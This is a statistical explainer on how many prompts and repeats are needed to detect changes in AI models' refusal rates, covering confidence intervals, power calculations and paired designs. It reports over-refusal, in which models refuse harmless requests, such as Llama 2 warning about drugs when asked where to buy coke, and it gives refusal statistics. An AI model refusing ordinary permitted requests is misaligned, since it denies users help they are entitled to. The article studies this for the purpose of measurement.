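# Sample sizes and sequential testing for measuring changes in AI model refusals

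## What a refusal rate measures and why it varies

Developers train large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests. A model should refuse to give bomb-making instructions, for example, but should explain how to close a frozen program. Evaluators test this by sending the model a stated set of requests, called prompts, and measuring the refusal rate, which is the share of responses they classify as refusals. After the developer updates the model, they send the same prompts again and compare the two rates. But the same model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, so the two rates will usually differ somewhat even if the update did not affect refusals. The number of prompts and attempts needed to tell a real change from this variation depends on what counts as a refusal and on what the rate is an average of.

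### Refusals, over-refusals and answers in between

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. It tends to happen when a harmless prompt shares words with harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about software. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe counterparts for *XSTest*. One of the models they tested, Meta's Llama 2, responded to a question about where to buy a can of coke with a warning about illegal drugs.

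More refusals are therefore an improvement on harmful prompts and a fault on harmless ones, and a rate that pools the two can hide changes in both. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones, and after an update refuses 80 and 20. It has got worse on both, but its overall refusal rate is still 50%. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured the two failures separately in 21 models with publicly downloadable weights. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts and produced unsafe content for 0.30% of the toxic ones; for DeepSeek-R1-7B the figures were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. The correlation between the two failures across all 21 models was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, but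 the individual cases are enough to show that a single refusal rate does not measure safety.

Some responses both refuse and help. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which covers answers that decline and then help anyway (for example, saying that killing time at the airport is unsafe, then suggesting ways to pass it). With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

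Researchers draw the line between refusal and compliance in different places. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, uses three labels, REFUSE, PARTIAL and COMPLY. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four, which it collapses into two for analysis. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step severity scale, on which a response that turns down the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative is a soft or partial refusal. Röttger and colleagues would call the same response a full refusal if it offered only alternatives. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) even counts a response as a refusal if it merely echoes the prompt or has nothing to do with it.

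Responses that fall between an answer and a refusal have become harder to set aside because some developers now train models to give them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI taught GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. Asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, GPT-5 declined to give the figures, then offered safety standards, advice on manufacturers' data sheets and help with a checklist for vendors. After an update like this, the refusal rate can rise or fall a lot depending only on how partial answers are counted. A comparison therefore needs to apply the same written rule for partial answers to both sets of responses.

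### Why a prompt has a refusal probability

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by the temperature T before the conversion, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). For example, suppose that at temperature 1 the response to a prompt opens with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, and that the opening determines whether the model refuses. The refusal rate is then 70% at temperature 1 and 84% at temperature 0.5. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, because the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%.

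What a prompt has, then, is a prompt-level refusal probability: the chance that a model, under fixed settings, refuses that particular prompt on a single attempt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, models safety failures this way, treating each response as an independent toss of a biased coin whose bias depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. The coin may be so lopsided that nobody ever sees the other face. It may also be close to fair. Larsen put each of 876 harmful prompts to four small models 20 times, and one request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. (Those 20 attempts covered four temperatures, so the ten refusals do not estimate the probability at any one of them.)

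Responses can still vary from run to run at temperature 0, the setting Röttger and colleagues used to make responses deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to the way servers group requests from many users into batches. The batch size changes with the load on the server, which changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model outputs, and this changes the rest of the response. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports this mechanism on a fixed list of prompts at temperature 0, where between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed from run to run.

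A more basic objection to lowering the temperature is that it changes the quantity being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this point about accuracy tests, and it also applies to refusals. Suppose the refusal probabilities of a large set of prompts are spread evenly between one third and 1, and a single token decides whether the model refuses. The average refusal rate is then two thirds. At temperature 0, the model always refuses prompts with a probability above one half and always answers those below it, so the refusal rate rises by about eight percentage points to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the lower setting is itself being studied, and repeating prompts to reduce noise.

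Some models no longer let evaluators choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for programmers, lists a default of 1.0 and warns that even 0.0 will not give fully deterministic results. But according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on that later model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects every value except the default of 1. Anyone who evaluates such a model has to average over random responses.

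### One prompt, these prompts, or all such prompts

If n prompts have refusal probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the observed refusal rate estimates their average, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model might be asking one of three questions, each of which calls for a different sample: whether one prompt's refusal probability has changed, whether the average over these prompts has changed, or whether the average has changed over the wider population of prompts they were meant to represent.

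For one prompt, the only useful data are repeats, meaning independent responses from the same model to that prompt. For a fixed list, such as 200 requests that a company has promised its regulator to block, the list includes every prompt of interest, so enough repeats of each can estimate the average refusal rate as precisely as needed. A claim about a wider population, such as requests for medical advice in general, also has uncertainty from which prompts were sampled, which only more prompts can reduce.

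*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between responses to the same question, from data noise, the variation from the selection of questions. It illustrates data noise with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model did better on those 100 questions, and repeating the test would give the same scores. But a new sample of 100 questions would typically change either score by about five, so the result is very little evidence about which model is better at such questions generally.

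The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its guidance on evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the statistics. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider population of questions. Wang and NIST both deal with correct answers, but their reasoning also applies to refusals because each response can be scored 0 or 1.

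A measured refusal rate can change for four reasons even when the model has not. Another equally sensible list of prompts would contain more or fewer requests that the model tends to refuse. Random generation gives different responses to the same prompt. The judge (the model, rule or person that classifies each response as a refusal or not) can mislabel a response or label it differently on a second reading. Load and rounding in the serving system can also alter a response, even at temperature 0.

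Adding prompts reduces the error from the choice of prompts, and repeating each prompt reduces the error from random generation. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that variation from random generation is smaller in more capable models, though for general quality scores, not refusals. Neither more prompts nor more repeats corrects a biased judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that adding prompts does not reduce error from the choice of judge, which was the largest source of variation in his test on safety ratings.

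### Eighteen refusals before, fifteen after

Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same borderline prompt 20 times before an update and gets 18 refusals, then 20 times after it and gets 15. The refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 75%. Did the model become less likely to refuse, or could the difference be due to chance?

The usual first step is to assume that nothing has changed and ask how surprising the data would be if that were true. This assumption is called the null hypothesis, and here it means that the prompt has the same refusal probability before and after the update. The model answered 7 of the 40 attempts, 2 before the update and 5 after. If the update made no difference, those 7 answers were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 attempts. There are 18,643,560 ways to place them, and 3,798,480 of these, or 20.4%, put two or fewer in the 20 attempts before the update. An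 equally lopsided split in the other direction would also have looked like a change, so the probability doubles. Given seven answers in total, an unchanged model would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

By convention, evaluators call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. This limits false alarms, also called type I errors, in which a test reports a change that did not happen. If the null hypothesis is true, no more than 5% of tests will raise a false alarm. With 18 refusals before the update, the count afterwards would have had to drop to 11 or fewer for the difference to be significant.

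A threshold that strict makes missed changes, or type II errors, more likely. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when that change exists. If the update really had lowered this prompt's refusal probability from 90% to 75%, the test just described would detect the drop in about 14% of studies with 20 attempts on each side. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore very weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

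The standard error expresses the same uncertainty in percentage points, as the typical distance between an estimate and the true value caused by sampling. For a refusal rate r from m independent attempts on one prompt, it is √(r(1 − r)/m), which gives 6.7 points for 18 out of 20 and 9.7 points for 15 out of 20. By the formula Miller gives for two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(6.7² + 9.7²), or about 11.8 points, which is not much smaller than the observed drop of 15 points.

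The standard error gives a confidence interval, a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the study, it contains the true value a stated share of the time. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Here it runs from a fall of 38 points to a rise of 8. The formula is only a rough approximation with counts this small, but a better one would still leave the result inconclusive. The update could have made the model far more willing to answer this prompt or slightly less willing, and the data are consistent with both.

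The calculation above assumed 20 repeats of a single prompt. Suppose the evaluator instead sent 20 different prompts once each, using the same 20 before and after, and got the same totals. The calculation is still a reasonable first estimate for a claim about the wider population of such prompts, although comparing the responses prompt by prompt can make it more precise. For a claim about these 20 prompts alone, it can greatly overstate the noise. In the extreme case where every prompt has a refusal probability of either 0 or 1, random generation adds no noise, and a fall from 18 refusals to 15 is a real change on these prompts, provided the judge makes no mistakes. If many of the prompts instead have refusal probabilities near 0.5, the same fall could easily be due to chance. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to send each prompt more than once.

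## The theory of a single refusal rate: intervals, small samples and rare events

The confidence intervals so far have extended 1.96 standard errors to each side of an estimate. This method is unreliable when a model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing. If a model refuses a prompt 20 times out of 20, the observed rate r is 1, the standard error √(r(1 − r)/m) is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 attempts had proved that the model never answers. Better methods exist for a single rate, and the choice matters for refusals because safety training pushes many of these rates towards 0 or 100%.

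### Four ways to compute an interval

The interval that just failed is called the Wald interval, or the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve from sample to sample. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. But the standard error depends on the true refusal probability p, which the evaluator doesn't know. The Wald formula uses the observed rate r instead, and a small sample can easily produce an r of exactly 0 or 1 when p is neither.

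The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but drops the substitution. It takes each possible value of p with the standard error that this p would produce, √(p(1 − p)/m), and includes p if r lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two values of p at the boundary gives

(r + z²/2m ± z√(r(1 − r)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96.

This interval is centred on the refusal rate the evaluator would have seen with about two more refusals and two more answers, so it doesn't shrink to a point when the observed rate is 0 or 100%.

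The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of a bell-curve approximation. For 18 refusals in 20, the lower limit is the refusal probability at which 18 or more refusals would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the one at which 18 or fewer would. The interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

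The fourth method is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values of p are plausible before seeing any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. A Beta prior is convenient for refusals because the update only requires addition. Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + refusals, b + answers). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of p as equally likely, and 18 refusals and 2 answers turn it into Beta(19, 3). The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval. Given the prior, p has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

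For 20 attempts on one prompt, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 18 refusals in 20 | 20 refusals in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

With 18 refusals, the Wald interval runs past 100%, which is impossible, and its lower limit is at least seven points above the others. With 20, the other three methods give lower limits of 83% or 84%. The Beta interval stops at 99.9% only because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. An evaluator who needs only a lower limit can leave out 5% at the bottom instead, which gives 86.7% to 100%.

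All four methods require independent observations, such as repeated responses to one prompt, or single responses to prompts drawn separately from a wider population. Miller warns against treating several responses to each prompt as independent when making a claim about that population. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 with the baseline framing refused on all 60 attempts at the borderline prompts, for which the paper gives a Wilson interval of 94.0% to 100%. The 60 attempts covered 12 prompts, with five attempts each. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, there are effectively only 12 observations, and the Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 starts at 75.8%.

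### How large a sample the Wald interval needs

Miller recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem (CLT) and reporting them next to every score, with the Wald interval as the 95% range. Miller says this requires a large number of questions but gives no minimum, and one of the worked examples, with invented models, has only 164. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points.

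Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where the true rate was known. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also fell short. Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated level even in the smallest samples, and they recommend either. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) had given much the same advice for small samples, recommending the Wilson interval or a Beta interval with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

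The 2.5-point shortfall understates the problem for refusal rates, which are often close to 0 or 100%. The Wald interval does much worse there, but only about 2% of the simulated rates lay within one point of either extreme. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 99%, and an evaluator makes 100 attempts. In 37% of such studies the model refuses every time, so the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and excludes the true rate. Overall, the Wald interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson and uniform-prior Beta intervals and 98% for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

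The Wald interval's coverage improves slowly with more attempts, rising to 87% with 500 and 93% with 1,000. At 500, the evaluator can expect five answers, which satisfies a common textbook rule for when the normal approximation is safe, but Brown and colleagues concluded that such rules cannot be trusted. "A few hundred" attempts is therefore too low a threshold when the model almost always refuses or almost always answers, because the number of responses of the rarer kind matters more than the total.

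The two sides agree on more than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests, and both want error bars on every score. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem usually suffices when its assumptions hold, and they say they worded the title to avoid implying a fixed cutoff. In large samples with refusal rates away from 0% and 100%, the choice of interval hardly matters. For 950 refusals in 1,000, the Wald interval is 93.6% to 96.4% and the Wilson interval is 93.5% to 96.2%. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, there is little reason to use the Wald interval for a single rate.

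Miller's approach has an advantage over the Wilson formula when prompts come in related groups, such as ten rewordings of one request. The Wilson formula assumes independent yes-or-no outcomes, while Miller's clustered standard error allows for the tendency of responses within a group to agree. But when Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, the intervals based on clustered standard errors were still too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals with the stated coverage at every sample size.

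Bowyer and colleagues' slowest Bayesian calculation took 200 milliseconds, which is trivial next to the time needed to run a language model, so the usual objection that Bayesian methods are slow carries little weight here. The other usual objection is that the result depends on the prior. When they used their uniform prior on true rates that were bunched together, the credible intervals were too wide with little data, but the problem shrank quickly as the data grew. This is reassuring about intervals for a rate, though the prior can matter far more for other questions about refusals.

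### Ruling out rare answers

A test of harmful prompts may produce no answers at all, and the evaluator then wants to know how often the model might still answer. Call the chance that it answers on a single attempt the compliance probability, q. The model refuses m times in a row with probability (1 − q)^m. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this probability 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

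For ten refusals in ten attempts, the bound is 25.9%. A model that answers a prompt one time in four would refuse all ten attempts in about 6% of tests, and one that answers one time in ten would do so in about 35%.

Taking logarithms turns (1 − q)^m = 0.05 into m × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the 95% upper bound on the compliance probability after m attempts with no answers is about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 300 attempts with no answers (299 by the exact formula), and bringing it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one answer is allowed, the 1% bound takes 473 attempts. These bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on one side, so they are somewhat tighter than the Clopper–Pearson limits in the table.

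A 1% chance that a model complies with a harmful request can matter a great deal, because a user can keep trying. Someone who sends the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one compliant response, but an evaluator who sends it only ten times has a 90% chance of seeing none.

The rule also works when refusals are the rare event. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. Gemini-3-Flash never did so in 3,600 responses. If those responses were independent, its refusal rate was below about 0.083%. This bound applies to the average over all nine languages, but refusals may cluster in a few of them. GPT-4o, for example, refused 0.44% of the time overall but 2.00% of the time in Zulu. Gemini-3-Flash gave 400 responses in each language, so its bound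 for any single language is nine times higher, at 0.75%.

An average over prompts can also hide a prompt that the model often answers. If the model refuses all three attempts at each of 100 harmful prompts, those 300 refusals put its average compliance probability on that list below 1%. But a model that answers one of those prompts half the time will still refuse it three times in a row in one test out of eight. Finding such a prompt takes more attempts at each prompt.

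### A refusal probability for each of 100 prompts

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimated a separate refusal probability for each prompt. They sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with an instruction to begin the response "Sure, here is". They set the temperature to 1 and analysed first 10 and then 50 responses per prompt. They marked stock refusal phrases as refusals and checked the remaining responses by hand. For each prompt's Beta posterior, they chose a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours values near 0 and 1, because they expected the model to refuse most prompts either almost always or almost never.

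When the model chose the most likely token at every step, it refused 98 of the 100 prompts. With 50 random responses per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94. These counts are compatible because they measure different things. A prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time will probably count as safe in the deterministic test but falls short of the 95% threshold. Longjohn and colleagues also estimated the lowest refusal probability on the list and found at least one harmful prompt that the model almost never refused, which the average refusal rate would have given little sign of.

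With only ten responses per prompt, the posterior put more weight on a smaller number of prompts being above the threshold, because ten are too few to establish a probability that high. Under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, ten refusals out of ten still leave about a 30% chance that the refusal probability is 95% or lower, compared with about 2% after fifty out of fifty.

In samples this small, the choice of prior can affect the result more than the data do. In a later version of the paper, Longjohn and colleagues compared five priors. With an average of five responses per prompt, the choice of prior changed the average error in the estimated count by at least 60 prompts out of 100. For example, if a model refuses a prompt five times out of five, the uniform prior gives a 26% probability that the prompt's refusal probability exceeds 95%, while Beta(0.1, 0.1), which strongly favours the extremes,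 gives 89%. After 50 refusals out of 50, the two priors give 93% and over 99%. An evaluator who reports how many prompts exceed a high threshold should therefore state the prior and use dozens of repeats.

Repeating every prompt fifty times takes a lot of computation, and many of the repeats may go to prompts whose behaviour is already clear. Longjohn and colleagues tested two algorithms that choose the next prompt after each response. Both pick the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts clear the threshold. The greedy algorithm predicts that response using the mean of each prompt's current posterior, while Thompson sampling uses a random draw from it. Both algorithms divide a fixed budget of responses among the prompts and do not decide when to stop.

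On the refusal test, over 1,000 runs of 5,000 responses each, neither algorithm had a significant advantage over cycling through the prompts in order. The model refused most prompts so reliably that nearly all of them needed the same long series of refusals to pass the 95% threshold, so the algorithms had little reason to favour one prompt over another. The later version tested lower thresholds, which clear-cut prompts pass or fail after a few attempts. At thresholds from 50% to 80%, the greedy algorithm needed 54% to 84% fewer responses to match the accuracy that cycling reached with its full budget. It saved no responses at 95%, and at 90% it never reached and held that accuracy.

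Choosing prompts this way complicates a before-and-after comparison. If the algorithm runs separately on each version of a model, the two versions receive different numbers of repeats on the same prompt, and part of the measured difference may come from that imbalance. Longjohn and colleagues address this by choosing each prompt for both versions at once. They simulated two systems solving 50 tasks, with 25 responses from each system. They identified the better system in 84.1% of runs with the joint method and 73.5% with cycling. Separate greedy sampling raised this to 91.8%, but the two systems received the same number of attempts on every task in only 6.3% of runs.

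## The theory of comparing two versions: how many prompts and how many repeats

Twenty attempts before an update and twenty after it were too few to show whether a prompt's refusal probability had fallen from 90% to 75%. An evaluator can work this out before sending any prompts, because the number of attempts required depends only on the two probabilities, the false alarm rate and the power. The calculation is short for independent attempts, but it changes a good deal when both versions answer the same prompts, as in most before-and-after tests.

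### Independent attempts

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below that threshold half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre.

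With n attempts on each version, the standard error of the difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal probabilities before and after the update. Setting the change equal to 2.8 of these standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
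| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 75% | 97 |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,060 |
| 50% | 45% | about 1,560 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |

The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, and its numbers are slightly too low in the top two rows, where the exact test from the earlier example would need roughly 70 and 110 attempts. The size of the change matters most because the formula squares it, so a change half as large takes about four times as many attempts. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) is about solving problems, not refusing them, but it gives nearly the same number as the fourth row, about 1,600 attempts on each side to resolve a five-point difference in success rates near 50%.

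An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts can use the same calculation in reverse to find the minimum detectable change, which is 2.8 standard errors of the difference. With 20 attempts per version and a starting rate of 90%, this is a drop of about 36 points. Smaller changes have less than an 80% chance of coming out significant.

These numbers hold when the evaluator repeats one prompt, or draws a fresh random sample of prompts for each version and sends each prompt once. They do not hold when the two versions share a set of different prompts or when each prompt in a set gets several responses.

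### Variation between prompts and within them

Suppose the evaluator sends n prompts K times each, and scores a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0. Miller splits the variance of such scores into two parts. The score of a response is the prompt's refusal probability pᵢ plus a random remainder. Since the remainder averages zero for every prompt, it is uncorrelated with pᵢ, and the two variances add up:

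variance of a single response = B + W

B is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the refusal probabilities differ across prompts. W is the within-prompt variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a refusal rate r, the two sum to r(1 − r). W is zero if the model always refuses some prompts and always answers the rest, and B is zero if every prompt has the same refusal probability.

Averaging K repeats divides W by K and doesn't change B, so the standard error of the refusal rate is √((B + W/K)/n). In Miller's example the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each prompt twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, running it six times cuts it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

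Two sets of prompts with the same average can differ in this split. In an example from NIST, a set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at questions about small tables of data, while the questions about logical fallacies were more alike. Repeats would therefore improve the precision of the score more on the fallacy questions.

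Treating all n × K responses as independent would give √(r(1 − r)/(nK)), which divides B by K as well as W. For a claim about the wider population of prompts, the true variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W)

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit code, reports design effects between 2.4 and 12.4 for 13 repeats of each task. The 13 repeats were therefore worth from about five independent observations down to barely more than one. For one model, the estimated effect was 27.6 points, below the 34.9 points that the study could reliably detect with only 36 tasks.

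### The same prompts before and after

When both versions answer the same n prompts, the evaluator can compute the change in refusal rate for each prompt. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of these changes divided by √n. This formula holds for any number of repeats, because the standard deviation already includes the noise that remains after averaging over repeats.

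To plan a study, it helps to know what the standard error consists of. In Miller's formula, with the same K for both versions, it is

√((D + W₁/K + W₂/K)/n)

W₁ and W₂ are the within-prompt variances of the old and new versions, and D is the variance across prompts of the true change in refusal probability. The between-prompt variance B no longer appears. If an update lowered every prompt's refusal probability by three percentage points, D would be zero however much those probabilities differed between prompts.

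The gain from pairing depends on how closely the two versions' refusals match from prompt to prompt. Miller considers two models whose scores on each question contain no random noise, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller's paper mistakenly gives 1/9, and so overstates the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference as 969. With the correct variance, its formula gives 727.) The correlation between two versions of one model will often be higher than 0.5.

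Suppose an evaluator has 200 prompts, sampled from a wider population. The old version refuses 160 of them with probability 0.98, another 20 with probability 0.5, and the last 20 with probability 0.05, for an average refusal rate of 83.9%. An update lowers the middle group's probability from 0.5 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. The average falls by two percentage points, to 81.9%.

For the old version's refusal rate, the total variance r(1 − r) is 0.839 × 0.161, or 0.135. The within-prompt part is 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.045, which leaves 0.090 between prompts. For the change, a tenth of the prompts move by 0.2 and the rest do not move, so D is 0.1 × 0.2² − 0.02², or 0.0036. The two within-prompt variances add 0.045 and 0.041. Dividing by 200 and taking square roots gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

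| Repeats per prompt | Old version's rate | Change, different prompts for each version | Change, same prompts | Power, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 16% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 72% |
| 14 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | over 99% |

Going from one response per prompt to ten barely improves the estimate of the old version's rate, but it cuts the error of the paired change by more than half. About two thirds of the variance in the rate comes from differences between prompts, which repeats cannot reduce. Those differences cancel in the paired change because each prompt is compared with itself. Only 4% of the remaining variance comes from D, and repeats can reduce the other 96%. If each version gets different prompts, the differences between prompts don't cancel, and even unlimited repeats leave an error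 of three points.

Fourteen repeats of each prompt are enough for 80% power. If the claim concerns only these 200 prompts, D also drops out, and nine repeats are enough.

Treating the responses as independent would misstate the errors of both the old version's rate and the change. With ten repeats, the error of the old version's rate would appear to be 0.8 points instead of 2.2. The error of the change would appear to be 1.2 points instead of 0.8, because treating the responses as independent also ignores the pairing. With more than about 54 repeats, the error of the change would be understated too. Averaging the repeats for each prompt first avoids both mistakes.

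### Prompts that come in groups

When a list contains rewordings or translations of the same request, the evaluator needs Miller's clustered standard error. For a paired comparison, the evaluator calculates how far each prompt's change deviates from the average change, adds up the deviations within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If prompts in the same group change in similar ways, their deviations add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. If they change independently, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

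Miller computed both kinds of error for Anthropic models' scores on three question-answering tests. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was almost twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

Grouping can make a two-point change too hard to detect reliably. Suppose the 200 prompts are ten wordings each of 20 requests, and the 20 prompts that moved are the wordings of two of them. D now averages out over 20 requests instead of 200 prompts, so the standard error cannot fall below about 1.3 points. Even unlimited repeats give a power of only about a third, so the evaluator needs more requests. The clustered standard error is also unreliable with so few groups, as Bowyer and colleagues found in their simulations.

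### How large the two kinds of noise are

The value of repeats depends on how W compares with D, and Wang measured the equivalent quantities on tests of correctness. Wang compared every pair of models on the same questions, over 100,000 pairs in all, and split the variance of each difference into data noise, which corresponds to D, and prediction noise, which corresponds to W₁ + W₂. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems about 1,000 times, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on 500 software problems, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so averaging 36 responses per problem would cut the total standard error by about three quarters.

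For models that solve about half the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator neither pairs nor averages. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, with one response per question, the paired error of a difference is about the same as the error of one model's score, √(r(1 − r)/n). The rule follows from a statistical model of question difficulty in which half the variance of a single response is within questions. In the 200-prompt example, only a third of the variance is within prompts, so the rule gives 2.6 points when the true error is 2.1. The rule will overstate the noise for any list made up mostly of prompts the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers. All of Wang's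 data concern right and wrong answers, and the variance of refusals may split differently within and between prompts.

In a small pilot, the variance of the observed changes overestimates D because it includes leftover prediction noise as well as real differences in how much each prompt's probability changed. With five repeats in the 200-prompt example, this variance would average 0.021, nearly six times the true D, and an evaluator who used it as D would conclude that further repeats were of little use. Wang subtracts an estimate of the leftover noise. Without this correction, an estimate from five responses per question on MATH500 was off by about 70%, even when Wang resampled the questions to make a test of 2,000. The correction is only for planning, and the standard error of the observed change should still include the leftover noise because the observed change contains it too.

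### Why a lower temperature does not help

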